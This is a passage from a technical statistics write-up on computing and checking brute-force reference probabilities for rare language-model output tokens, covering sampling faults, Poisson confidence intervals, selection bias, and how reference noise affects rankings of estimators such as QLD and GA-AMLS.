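The sums over the vocabulary have a similar problem. When a program adds up 48,262 probabilities in 32-bit floats, adding a value below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't change a running sum near 1, so very rare tokens late in the list are never sampled. Using 64-bit floats for both the sums and the random points solves both problems. Comparing how often each input token appears with its specified probability tests whether the fix worked. This test doesn't involve the model, so it takes little enough compute to run at full scale.

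Repeated seeds are another danger. A random number generator computes its sequence from a starting value, the seed, so two machines with the same seed draw the same inputs. If eight machines share a seed, the run contains 2²⁹ different inputs, each counted eight times. Every count is then a multiple of eight, and the smallest non-zero reference value is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Partial repeats are harder to notice. Suppose each batch's seed is the machine's number plus the batch's number. Batch 1 on machine 0 then gets the same seed as batch 0 on machine 1. With eight machines and 8,192 batches on each, there are only 8,199 different seeds for 65,536 batches. A job that crashes and restarts from its original seed also repeats inputs. The remedy is to give every batch in the run its own number and derive the seed from that.

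The inputs can also change if a program converts the sampled tokens to text and back into tokens before running the model. In a hex input, for example, the neighbouring tokens "a" and "5" might come back as a single token "a5", if the vocabulary has one. The input is then shorter than it should be, and its probability under the input distribution is different. The program should pass the token IDs straight to the model.

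### Faults in running the model

All eight sample inputs in Wu's thesis begin with the start token. TransformerLens adds this token automatically to text but not to token numbers, which are what a sampling program should supply. A program that relies on the automatic behaviour will therefore omit the start token, and one that adds it by hand and then passes text may include it twice. In both cases the run finishes normally and the counts add up to 2³², but they are correct only for a different input distribution.

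The published input lengths could lead to this mistake. The sample icl input has 29 tokens after the start token, which matches its stated length. The sample english input seems to have 25, which matches its stated length of 26 only if the start token is counted. When rebuilding the testbeds, it is safer to take the inputs from the code than to infer them from the lengths.

Inputs in the colon example can also contain an end-of-text marker in the middle, as the sample input does, because their tokens follow the frequencies in Python code, where the marker separates files. A program that cuts inputs at this marker, or hides it from the model as padding, will run the model on the wrong input. The simplest way to check for all of these mistakes is to print a few inputs exactly as they reach the model.

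Near-ties between logits cause subtler errors. To save time, researchers often run models in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. In bfloat16, a variant with fewer digits and a wider range, they are 0.0625 apart. Two logits closer than the spacing can round to the same value, and the software then chooses between them by some fixed rule, such as taking the lower token number.

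Rounding affects rare targets more than common ones, because when a rare target has the largest logit, its margin is usually small. Suppose the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the target has the largest logit on one in a billion inputs. This happens only when the gap is at least six standard deviations above its mean, and the average margin is then only about 0.16. Rounding the final logits to bfloat16 shifts the effective threshold by about 0.03, which makes the count about 20% too high if ties go to the target and about 20% too low if they don't. In the standard 16-bit format the change is about 2%. Rounding inside the layers adds to both figures. Real gaps may not be normally distributed, so these numbers only indicate the likely size of the effect.

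Even in 32-bit precision, the last digits of a logit can depend on the batch size and the hardware, because the software may add the numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding. This changes which token has the highest logit for very few inputs, but someone who repeats a run with the same seeds on another machine may not get exactly the same counts.

As with enumeration, the estimators and the reference run should use the same number format. Otherwise, errors in a bfloat16 reference run would count against 32-bit estimators.

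### Checking the whole run

Most of these faults show up if the program saves the counts in shards, parts of the run with their own counters. With 64 shards of 2²⁶ inputs each, a token with 6,400 hits should have about 100 in each shard. The shard counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so most of the counts should lie between 80 and 120. To test this, the program can square each shard's difference from the average, divide by the average, and add up the results over all the shards. If nothing is wrong, the total should be close to 63, the number of shards minus one.

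Suppose the shards are eight machines, and seven of them count about 1,000 hits for a token while the eighth counts 1,200 because it runs at a different precision. The total is 34, compared with about 7 for a sound run. By chance alone, a total this large would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. With 48,262 tokens to test, a few extreme totals will appear anyway, so it's more useful to check whether there are many more of them than chance predicts, and whether the same machine is responsible for them. For tokens with only a handful of hits, it's better to pool many tokens of similar frequency before testing.

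This test misses some of the faults described above. If shards come in identical pairs because of repeated seeds, each shard still scatters normally around the average, and the total looks fine. Comparing the shards directly reveals the duplicates, since two independent shards will practically never agree on all 48,262 counts. To detect partial overlap, one can check whether two shards deviate from the average in the same direction for the same tokens more often than independent shards would. No comparison of shards can reveal a fault they all share, such as a missing start token.

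A second program written from scratch, ideally with a different software library, can help find these shared faults using far fewer inputs. With 2²⁴ inputs, or 1/256 of the full run, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁴ gets about 1,700 hits, enough to measure its probability to within about 2.4%. A wrong start token or a wrong set of input probabilities would change the probabilities of many common tokens by much more than that. But the smaller run has too few inputs to measure the rare tokens, so it can miss faults that mainly affect them, such as coarse random numbers and near-ties.

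Importance sampling can check the reference probabilities of the rarest targets. ITGIS suits this better than MHIS because the weight of every ITGIS hit can be calculated exactly, whereas MHIS weights depend on an estimated normalizing constant. One could run ITGIS on a few rare targets with a much larger budget than in the test and compare the results with the counts. If an estimate with many hits is well above the reference value, the reference run has probably missed something. An estimate below the reference value is weaker evidence of an error, because importance sampling often comes out too low when its altered distribution gives too little probability to some of the inputs that trigger the target.

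To allow near-ties to be checked later, the program can save the first 100 inputs that produce each token. Because the inputs are independent, these are a fair sample of all the inputs that produce that token. If each input has 33 tokens, including the start token, this takes at most 330 megabytes. For tokens with a probability below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, the program will usually save every input that produces them. The saved inputs can then be rerun in 64-bit precision to count how many still produce the same token.

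Rerunning only the hits is misleading because it can remove false hits but can't find missed ones, so the corrected count can only fall. The program should also save inputs where the second-largest logit came within a small margin of the largest, along with both tokens. If the margin is wider than the rounding error, rerunning these inputs together with the hits will catch changes in both directions.

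Finally, the sampling program can be tested on a case with a known exact answer. The version that takes the least compute has one free token, which allows 48,262 possible inputs. The model runs once on each input, and its outputs are stored in a table. The sampling program then draws the full 2³² inputs but looks up each output in the table instead of running the model. This tests the random numbers, seeds and counters under the real load with very little compute. The token probabilities should be unequal, with some as small as 10⁻⁸, so that the test can expose coarse random numbers.

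If a token's exact probability is p, its count should differ from 2³² × p by about the square root of 2³² × p. Tokens that no input produces provide a stricter test, because a single hit proves that something is wrong.

A second test that has two free tokens and runs the real model would also check the forward passes. Enumeration and sampling together take about one and a half times as many passes as an ordinary reference run, which is worthwhile for a program that will produce many testbeds.

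### What to keep and publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full list of 48,262 counts with the number of inputs. Readers can't tell from a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ alone that it is based on five hits. With the count and the number of inputs, they can work out the error, and two groups can combine independent runs by adding their counts. For example, five hits in one run of 2³² inputs and three in another make eight hits in 2³³ inputs. The list should include tokens with zero hits so that a later group can extend the run without losing them.

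If a publication gives only probabilities, a reader can often recover the counts. Every value from a plain run of 2³² inputs is a whole number divided by 2³², and 32-bit floats store such values exactly for counts up to 2²⁴, which covers all the targets. Multiplying each value by 2³² should therefore give its count, a whole number. If the result isn't whole, the run used a different sample size, the counts were divided by something other than 2³², or the file contains rounded values.

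A report of the counts should include the list of target tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe the same selection rule as Wu and Hilton, but the rule draws 256 tokens at random, so two groups that apply it separately will score their estimators on partly different targets.

Repeating the run also requires the exact token probabilities at each position, because a description such as "weighted by frequency in Python code" doesn't specify which code was counted or how much of it. It also requires the start token convention, the number format, the batch size, the software versions and the rule for generating seeds. A library can change its random number generator between versions, so seeds alone may not be enough to recreate the inputs, and the stored hits should contain the tokens themselves.

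## How uncertain a probability counted from a few hits is

Even a run without these faults gives slightly wrong probabilities, because the program draws its inputs at random. A second run with new seeds would count a different number of hits for nearly every token. The difference hardly matters for a token with 40,000 hits, but the rarest targets in the standard test have only five hits.

### The error that comes from counting

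Each input is a hit for a given token with the token's true probability p, whatever the other inputs do. The number of hits K among n inputs therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a very biased coin. It has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The reference probability is K/n, which is right on average and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

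√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

When p is at most 10⁻⁵, the factor 1 − p makes no practical difference, so the relative error depends only on np, the expected number of hits.

When n is huge and p is tiny, the binomial distribution is almost identical to a Poisson distribution, which has the expected number of hits λ = np as its only parameter:

Pr[K = k] = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The table applies both formulas to a run of 2³² inputs. Parulekar and Liu use the same model and give the same figures for the last three rows.

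| True probability | Expected hits | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

At the bottom of the range, the most likely count is four, but only 19% of runs give exactly four hits. About 20% give two or fewer, so the measured probability is less than half the true one. Another 3% give nine or more, so the measured probability is more than double the true one.

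Graders compare probabilities across several orders of magnitude, so the error on a logarithmic scale is also useful. The base-10 logarithm of the reference value has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√(np). With five expected hits (np = 5), this is 0.19, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

Errors like these affect a large part of the standard test. Parulekar and Liu sorted its 5,926 targets by number of hits, and 1,310 of them (22%) had between 5 and 19. The US National Center for Health Statistics used to withhold birth and death rates based on fewer than 20 events. Parker, Talih and colleagues (2023) equate that threshold to a relative standard error of 23% in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*. The center's new standards instead use a minimum sample size and the relative width of a confidence interval.

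The formula assumes independent inputs. If eight machines share a seed, the true error is √8, or 2.8, times what the formula gives.

### A range for the true probability

The formula for the error also contains the true probability, which is unknown, so the measured count is usually substituted. Five hits then give an error of 1/√5, or 45%. But five hits could also come from a token whose expected count is two or ten, in which case the substitute would be well off. A confidence interval accounts for this by giving the range of true values that could plausibly have produced the count.

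The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the expected number of hits at which the observed count or more has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the expected number at which the observed count or fewer has a probability of 2.5%. For five observed hits, the limits are 1.62 and 11.67. A token with 1.62 expected hits gets five or more in 2.5% of runs, and a token with 11.67 gets five or fewer in 2.5% of runs.

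Nobody needs to search for these limits by trial and error, because Poisson probabilities are related to the chi-square distribution, another standard distribution in statistics. If χ²(q; ν) is the value below which a chi-square variable with ν degrees of freedom falls with probability q, then for k hits

lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives this formula with the limits for small counts. Zielinski (2021) traces the general form to a 1936 paper by Garwood. Dividing the limits by 2³² turns them into probabilities:

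| Hits | Measured probability | 95% limits, in hits | 95% limits, as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.025 to 5.6 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹² to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 to 11.7 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 37.1 to 65.9 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

With five hits, the upper limit is about seven times the lower one. With 50 hits it is less than twice the lower one.

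Epidemiologists do the same calculation when they count rare deaths. The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a pair of factors for every count from 1 to 99. Multiplying the measured rate by each factor gives the two limits, as the State of Oregon explains in its guidance on rates. For five events the factors are 0.325 and 2.334. The smallest count for which both limits are within a factor of two of the measured value is 12, where the factors are 0.517 and 1.747, so 12 hits is a reasonable minimum for a reference value that should be right to within a factor of two.

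The exact interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be. Hits come in whole numbers, so the probabilities beyond the two limits can't both be exactly 2.5% for every true value, and McMaster University notes that the interval always contains the true value more than 95% of the time. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, the interval contains it in 97.4% of runs. This interval is built from two one-sided tests, and Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, found that intervals built from a single two-sided test are less conservative. The difference is too small to matter for reference probabilities.

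The confidence level also applies to each token's interval separately. Among 256 targets with 95% intervals, up to about 13 should miss the true value, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

### Why the usual interval fails at five hits

Many programs and textbooks compute a 95% interval, called the normal or Wald interval, as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For five hits, this gives 5 ± 1.96 × √5, or 0.6 to 9.4 hits.

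Both limits are too low. A token with 0.6 expected hits would get five or more in only about one in 2,200 runs, so the lower limit includes implausible values. A token with 9.4 expected hits would get five or fewer in about 9% of runs, so the upper limit excludes plausible values. This happens because the formula treats the distribution as symmetric and calculates the standard error from the count itself. A run that happens to get few hits therefore produces both a low estimate and a narrow interval. Teaching notes from McGill University include a related warning that the Poisson distribution at the lower limit is skewed unless the count is large.

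For counts of one to three, the lower limit of the Wald interval is negative. For a count of zero, the interval has no width, a result described as "ridiculous" in notes from the University of Minnesota.

The share of runs in which the Wald interval contains the true value can also change sharply with a small change in the token's probability. It is 92% for a token at 10⁻⁹ but 85% for one at 1.12 × 10⁻⁹, because the upper limit of the interval from two hits lies between those two probabilities. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed that the standard interval for a binomial proportion has this erratic behaviour even when the proportion isn't close to 0 or 1. Their *Interval Estimation in Exponential Families* (2003) compares the standard interval with three alternatives for distributions including the Poisson.

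The Wald interval becomes more accurate as the number of hits grows. For 50 hits it runs from 36.1 to 63.9, and the exact interval runs from 37.1 to 65.9, so either is adequate.

### Tokens that never appear

A count of zero still puts an upper limit on a token's probability. The chance that a token with probability p gets no hits in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−np). Setting this to 5% gives np = 3.0. So if a token never appears, its probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result that medical researchers call the rule of three. For 2³² inputs, the bound is 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

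Software doesn't always give this number. According to R Documentation's *pois.conf.int*, one R function for Poisson intervals returns an upper limit of 3.689 for zero events and another returns 2.996. The first allows a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, as the exact interval above does, and the second allows the full 5%. The second makes more sense for zero hits, since no error is possible on the lower side.

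The bound applies to one token chosen before the run, not to all the unseen tokens together, of which there may be tens of thousands. A token at 10⁻⁹ gets no hits in 1.4% of runs, so if a testbed had 200 tokens near that probability, about three of them would get no hits. Dividing the 5% error probability by the number of tokens gives a bound that holds for all 48,262 tokens at once with 95% confidence. In that case np = 13.8 and the bound is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is well inside the range the test covers.

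The total probability of all the unseen tokens is much easier to estimate. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of tokens with exactly one hit divided by n, and the Poisson formula shows why. A token with λ expected hits gets none with probability e^(−λ) and exactly one with probability λe^(−λ). The second probability is λ times the first, so summing over the vocabulary shows that the expected sum of λ over unseen tokens equals the expected number of tokens seen once. Dividing by n turns expected hits into probability.

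If N₁ tokens were seen once and N₂ were seen twice, the standard error of the estimated total probability of the unseen tokens is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n. In the earlier example, 2,000 tokens were seen once. If another 1,000 were seen twice, the estimated total of 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ would have a standard error of about 3%. If 30,000 tokens were unseen, their average probability would be 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, about 45 times lower than the bound for any one of them.

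### When the same run chooses the targets and measures them

The error table applies to a token chosen in advance, but Wu and Hilton used the same run to choose the target tokens and to estimate their probabilities. A token needs at least five hits to qualify, so tokens near this limit tend to be kept if chance raises their hit count and dropped if chance lowers it.

| True probability | Chance of at least five hits | Average measured value when it gets them |
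|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 43% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 93% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ qualifies in about one run in 15, and when it does, its reference value is on average two and a half times too high. The exact confidence interval contains the true probability in only 66% of those runs. For a qualifying token with a true probability below 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the interval never contains the true value, because even the interval for five hits, the minimum to qualify, starts at about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

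Dropping tokens below the lower limit raises the average measured value of each token near it, but the reference values near the limit are not necessarily too high as a group. The tokens with exactly five hits include some that were expected to get eight or nine, as well as some that were expected to get fewer than five. Whether the group's values are too high overall depends on how many tokens there are of each kind.

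The Poisson formula makes this precise. For any token,

λ × Pr[K = k] = (k + 1) × Pr[K = k + 1]

The identity behind the Good–Turing estimate is the case k = 0. Adding up both sides over all tokens, and writing Nₖ for the number of tokens with k hits, gives an estimate of the average true λ among tokens that got k hits:

(k + 1) × Nₖ₊₁ / Nₖ

Statisticians call this Robbins' formula or the Good–Turing estimate. The true average for tokens with five hits is below five if 6 × N₆ is less than 5 × N₅, that is, if the number of tokens drops by more than a sixth from five hits to six.

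Measured probabilities are too high on average when lower probability bands contain more tokens. Suppose that each tenfold band of probability contains 10ᵃ times as many tokens as the band above it. The true expected count for tokens with k hits is then k − a on average. If every band contains the same number of tokens, a is 0 and the measured values are right on average. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule that the r-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/r, each band has ten times as many tokens as the one above, so a is 1. A token with five hits should then have had four on average, so its reference value is 25% too high. If there are few tokens below the cut-off, a can be negative, and the measured values are then too low on average.

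The standard testbeds seem to be close to the even case. Besides the 1,310 targets with 5 to 19 hits, Parulekar and Liu counted 718 with 20 to 49, 977 with 50 to 199, 1,382 with 200 to 1,999 and 1,539 with 2,000 or more. Adjusted for the widths of these bands, the counts are about 2,060, 1,780, 1,610, 1,380 and 1,160 targets per tenfold range, from the rarest band to the most common. The density rises slowly towards the rare end, and the two steps nearest the cut-off correspond to an a of about 0.1. If the trend continues below the cut-off, the expected count for tokens with five hits is about 4.9 on average, and selection makes their reference values only 2% or 3% too high.

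That is far smaller than the random error of around 45%, so selection bias is probably a minor problem for the published averages. But the figures pool 24 testbeds, and a single testbed could have a much steeper distribution. The figures also concern averages, not individual tokens. When tokens are spread evenly, those with five hits have a median true expected count of 4.7 hits, and 43% of them have a true probability below 10⁻⁹, outside the range the test is meant to cover.

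### Correcting the values from the histogram

Robbins' formula needs only the number of tokens with each count, which any run that keeps the full list of counts can supply. Suppose that 120 tokens in a testbed had five hits and 90 had six. The corrected value for every token with five hits is

6 × 90 / 120 = 4.5 hits, or 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 1.16 × 10⁻⁹.

If 110 tokens had six hits, the result would be 5.5 hits, and the correction would raise the reference value to 1.28 × 10⁻⁹.

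The two numbers of tokens are themselves random. With 120 and 90 tokens, the relative error of their ratio is about 14%, so the corrected figure is 4.5 give or take 0.6, and the correction of half a hit is no larger than its error. The formula can even give tokens with six hits a lower value than tokens with five if it is applied naively to a whole histogram. A better method is to fit a smooth curve to the histogram over, say, hit counts of 1 to 50, and then apply the formula to the curve. The low hit counts matter most because they show how many tokens lie just below the cut-off, and a publication that lists only the eligible tokens leaves them out.

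The correction also gives every token with five hits the same new value. This fixes the group's average but doesn't make any individual value more precise.

### Measuring the targets on a fresh sample

A second run removes the selection bias without any assumptions about the other tokens. The first run determines which tokens are targets, and the reference values come only from the second run's counts on new inputs. Those counts don't depend on the luck that got a token selected, so the reference values are right on average for each target and the exact intervals are valid.

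Adding the two counts would bring back part of the bias. A token with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that qualified averages 5.5 hits in the first run and 2.1 in the second. The pooled estimate is 3.8 hits per run, which is 77% too high.

The second run will find no hits for 1.4% of targets whose true probability is 10⁻⁹ and 12% of those at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A reference value of zero is a problem because Wu and Hilton's scoring formula takes the logarithm of the reference probability, and dropping these targets would introduce selection again. A larger second run avoids most of the problem. With four times as many inputs, a target at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has 8.6 expected hits and gets none in only about one in 5,400 runs.

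Anyone who has already saved a run of 2³² inputs in shards can do something similar without running the model again, by choosing targets on half the shards and measuring their probabilities on the other half. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, using half the run leaves 2.1 expected hits and raises the relative standard error from 48% to 68%. The bias appears to be so small in the standard testbeds that splitting the run would not be worth the larger error there. Splitting makes more sense when the low end of the histogram is steep.

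### How many inputs a run needs

The formula for the error can be turned round to plan a run. To measure a probability p with a relative standard error of ε, the run needs

n = 1/(p × ε²)

inputs. This is the same as requiring 1/ε² expected hits, whatever the probability.

| Relative standard error | Expected hits needed | Inputs needed at 10⁻⁹ | Compared with 2³² | Lowest probability that 2³² inputs can measure this well |
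|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.93 times | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20% | 25 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.8 times | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 100 | 10¹¹ | 23 times | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5% | 400 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 93 times | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10¹³ | 2,330 times | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the relative error takes four times as many inputs. With the standard 2³² inputs, the relative error is 50% for the smallest probabilities in the range and 10% or less for probabilities above about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

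The probabilities aren't known beforehand, but planning for the lower end of the range is enough, since more common tokens will have smaller relative errors. The alternative is to keep the same number of inputs and raise the lower limit on target probabilities. Someone who wants relative errors of at most 10% from 2³² inputs should only accept targets with probabilities above 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ and state this limit when describing the test.

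### Stopping after a fixed number of hits

A program can keep drawing inputs until the target has a fixed number of hits, r, instead of fixing the number of inputs in advance, and record how many inputs, N, that took. The relative error is then about 1/√(r − 2), or 10% with 102 hits, regardless of the token's probability p, so one can choose the precision without knowing p.

If a run stops at the r-th hit, after N inputs, the estimate r/N is too high on average by a factor of about r/(r − 1), because the run always ends on a hit. The excess is about 1% for 100 hits and 25% for five. The estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) corrects this exactly. The bias is largest when a researcher stops at the first hit and reports 1/N. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, that estimate averages about 21 times the true probability, because occasional early hits give very large values.

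Stopping after a fixed number of hits works well when a study covers a few specific tokens and gives each its own run. A token that turns out to have a probability of 10⁻⁷ needs about a billion inputs for 100 hits, whereas a run planned for 10⁻⁹ would have used a hundred billion. This saves no inputs when one run covers the whole vocabulary, because the run has to continue until the rarest target has enough hits.

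The rule also needs a cap on the number of inputs, because otherwise the program would run forever on a token that the model never outputs. If the program reaches the cap before the target has r hits, the estimate is the number of hits divided by the number of inputs. If it reaches r hits first, the estimate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). The estimate is still right on average.

Stopping rules that nobody wrote down can bias the estimate. Suppose a researcher sees that an interesting token has only three hits after 2³² inputs and adds batches until it has five. The extra inputs are valid, but dividing five by the total number of inputs overstates the probability for the same reason as before. Adding a batch does not cause this bias if its size is fixed in advance, all of it is counted for every token, and the decision to add it doesn't depend on the counts.

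## How errors in the reference affect comparisons between estimators

Graders compare each estimate with a reference value, so the counting error in the reference ends up in the estimator's score. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference probability divided by the estimate

The loss is zero when the two values agree and positive otherwise. It depends only on their ratio, so a given relative error has the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimator's score on a testbed is its average loss over the targets.

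### What a perfect estimator would score

Suppose an estimator returns the exact probability of a token with λ expected hits, and the reference run counts K hits. Then x is K/λ, which we can write as 1 + δ, where δ is the relative error of the reference. The loss is δ − ln(1 + δ), or about δ²/2 when δ is small. The average of δ² is 1/λ, the square of the relative standard error, so

average loss of a perfect estimator ≈ 1/(2λ)

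This noise floor is approximately 0.1 at 5 expected hits, 0.025 at 20 and 0.01 at 50. The approximation is slightly low for small counts. At 5 expected hits, the exact average over runs with at least one hit is 0.11.

The table estimates the effect on a whole test. It uses the number of targets that Parulekar and Liu reported in each band of hits, and assumes that targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band.

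| Hits in the reference run | Targets | Share of all targets | Average loss of a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1,310 | 22% | 0.058 |
| 20 to 49 | 718 | 12% | 0.017 |
| 50 to 199 | 977 | 16% | 0.005 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 1,382 | 23% | 0.001 |
| 2,000 or more | 1,539 | 26% | 0.0001 |

The average over all 5,926 targets is 0.016, or just under 0.02 without the approximation. The 22% of targets with fewer than 20 hits account for four fifths of the average.

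Wu and Hilton's scores are much larger than the noise floor of 0.016, ranging from 0.55 for the best method on one testbed to nearly 3 for a constant guess. An estimator that was typically wrong by 18% would score 0.016. To score 0.55 by making the same error on every target, it would have to be about 2.5 times too low or 3.6 times too high. Reference noise therefore makes up about 3% of even the best published score, and Wu and Hilton's broad ranking of the methods does not depend on it.

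### Why most of the noise cancels in a ranking

Graders use the same reference values for every method. If a token happens to get nine hits when it should have had four, every estimator's score for that token is based on the same wrong value. For estimates a and b of the same token, the difference between the two losses is

(K/n) × (1/a − 1/b) + ln(a/b)

where n is the number of inputs in the reference run. The logarithm of the reference has dropped out, and what remains is proportional to K/n. Since K/n is right on average, the difference is right on average too. The noise raises both scores by the same expected amount.

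Economists know this result from a similar problem. They never observe the variance of a share's return on a given day, so they grade forecasts of it against a noisy substitute, such as the square of that day's return. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) works out which losses keep the expected ranking of two forecasts the same when the substitute is noisy but right on average. One of them is QLIKE, which is the Itakura–Saito loss without the terms that don't involve the forecast. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) shows that the losses with this property are exactly the Bregman class, which also includes squared error.

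The squared error of the logarithm, another common way to grade probability estimates, doesn't have this property. The average log of the hit count is lower than the log of the expected count, so the expected loss is lowest for an estimate below the true probability, by about 10% at five expected hits and 2.5% at 20. The distortion can be much larger with a noisier reference. Patton found that when a squared return is used in place of the true variance and returns are normally distributed, some popular losses are lowest on average for forecasts as low as a quarter of the true variance, and others for forecasts three times the true variance. He considers this an explanation for the conflicting rankings in the volatility forecasting literature.

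Even with a suitable loss, the cancellation holds only on average, and on a single rare target the worse estimator often has the lower loss. Suppose a token has a true probability of 10⁻⁹, and one estimator returns exactly 10⁻⁹ while another returns 2 × 10⁻⁹. The second has the lower Itakura–Saito loss whenever the reference run counts six or more hits, which happens in 26% of runs. But the token becomes a target only if it gets at least five hits, and among the runs in which it does, the second estimator has the lower loss 61% of the time. For a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁸, an estimator that returns twice the true value has the lower loss in fewer than 1% of runs.

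The jump from 26% to 61% is the selection bias described earlier, and it favours methods that overestimate. On the standard testbeds, its effect on overall scores is probably tiny. If tokens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a perfect estimator would score best by raising all its estimates by about 3%, which would lower its average loss by less than 0.001.

Averaging over a testbed removes most of the remaining random error. If one estimator is exact and another is too low by a factor of three on all 256 targets, their average losses differ by 0.90, and reference noise adds a random error of only about 0.02 to that difference.

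The reference values could still be used to rank much better estimators. If two estimators had typical random errors of 10% and 20%, their losses would be about 0.005 and 0.02 against perfect reference values, and about 0.021 and 0.036 against the actual ones. The difference is 0.015 in both cases, and errors in the reference add a random error of about 0.0025 to it. But most of the better estimator's measured loss would come from errors in the reference, so its loss would appear only 1.7 times lower than the other's when it is really four times lower.

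### Curves fitted to the reference

Before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton replaced each of its estimates s with a × sᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and testbed to minimise the loss against the reference values. The constant b turns estimates of zero, for which the loss would be infinite, into small positive numbers.

Fitting to noisy values usually makes a score look better than it should, because the curve follows some of the noise. The effect is small here, since three parameters fitted to 256 targets would absorb about 1% of the noise. Wu and Hilton also scored each target with a curve fitted only to the others, so a target's own counting error could not affect its curve.

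The curve compensates for errors that all the reference values share. In the earlier example of a counter that stops too soon, every reference probability was 2.5 times too high. Multiplying a and b by 2.5 corrects for this exactly, so every method would get the same fitted score as with correct values. The ranking would not change, but good fitted scores are therefore no evidence that the reference values are on the right scale.

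Parulekar and Liu object to the fit for a different reason. A developer who wants to estimate an unknown probability has no reference values to fit a curve to. They instead score the raw estimates with what they call the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which is finite for estimates of zero. This loss still uses the reference values to weight the targets and set the penalty for zero, but not to change the estimates.

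Scoring the raw estimates instead of the fitted ones changed the ranking far more than reference noise could. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's fitted scores. In the raw scores on the one-layer model, with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, QLD has an average loss of 67, against 225 for ITGIS and 456 for MHIS, mostly because the importance sampling methods often return zero. Part of the change may come from a bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in the public QLD code, which had wrongly rejected some valid solutions in one step.

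### What happened when the noisiest targets were removed

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's last internal vectors. It then moves a population of simulated vectors towards the target in stages and multiplies the shares that survive each stage. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD.

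*Computing reference probabilities of rare language model outputs by brute force* repeats the comparison between the two methods using only targets with at least 20 hits, and again using only those with at least 50, to check whether reference noise affects it. The first filter removes the lowest band of targets, and the second removes the lowest two, which together hold 2,028 targets, or 34%. The relative standard error of the remaining reference values is at most about 22% with the first filter and 14% with the second.

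They also scored the two methods separately for each band of hits, using the version of their loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Each cell in the table below gives QLD's average loss, then GA-AMLS's.

| Hits | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 138.6 / 18.2 | 108.0 / 18.5 | 95.3 / 18.6 |
| 20 to 49 | 96.1 / 18.6 | 76.0 / 17.4 | 71.6 / 16.2 |
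| 50 to 199 | 72.8 / 16.2 | 50.6 / 20.7 | 44.7 / 12.3 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 34.3 / 20.7 | 36.1 / 28.4 | 33.5 / 20.5 |
| 2,000 or more | 14.4 / 13.3 | 14.9 / 89.2 | 9.9 / 30.7 |

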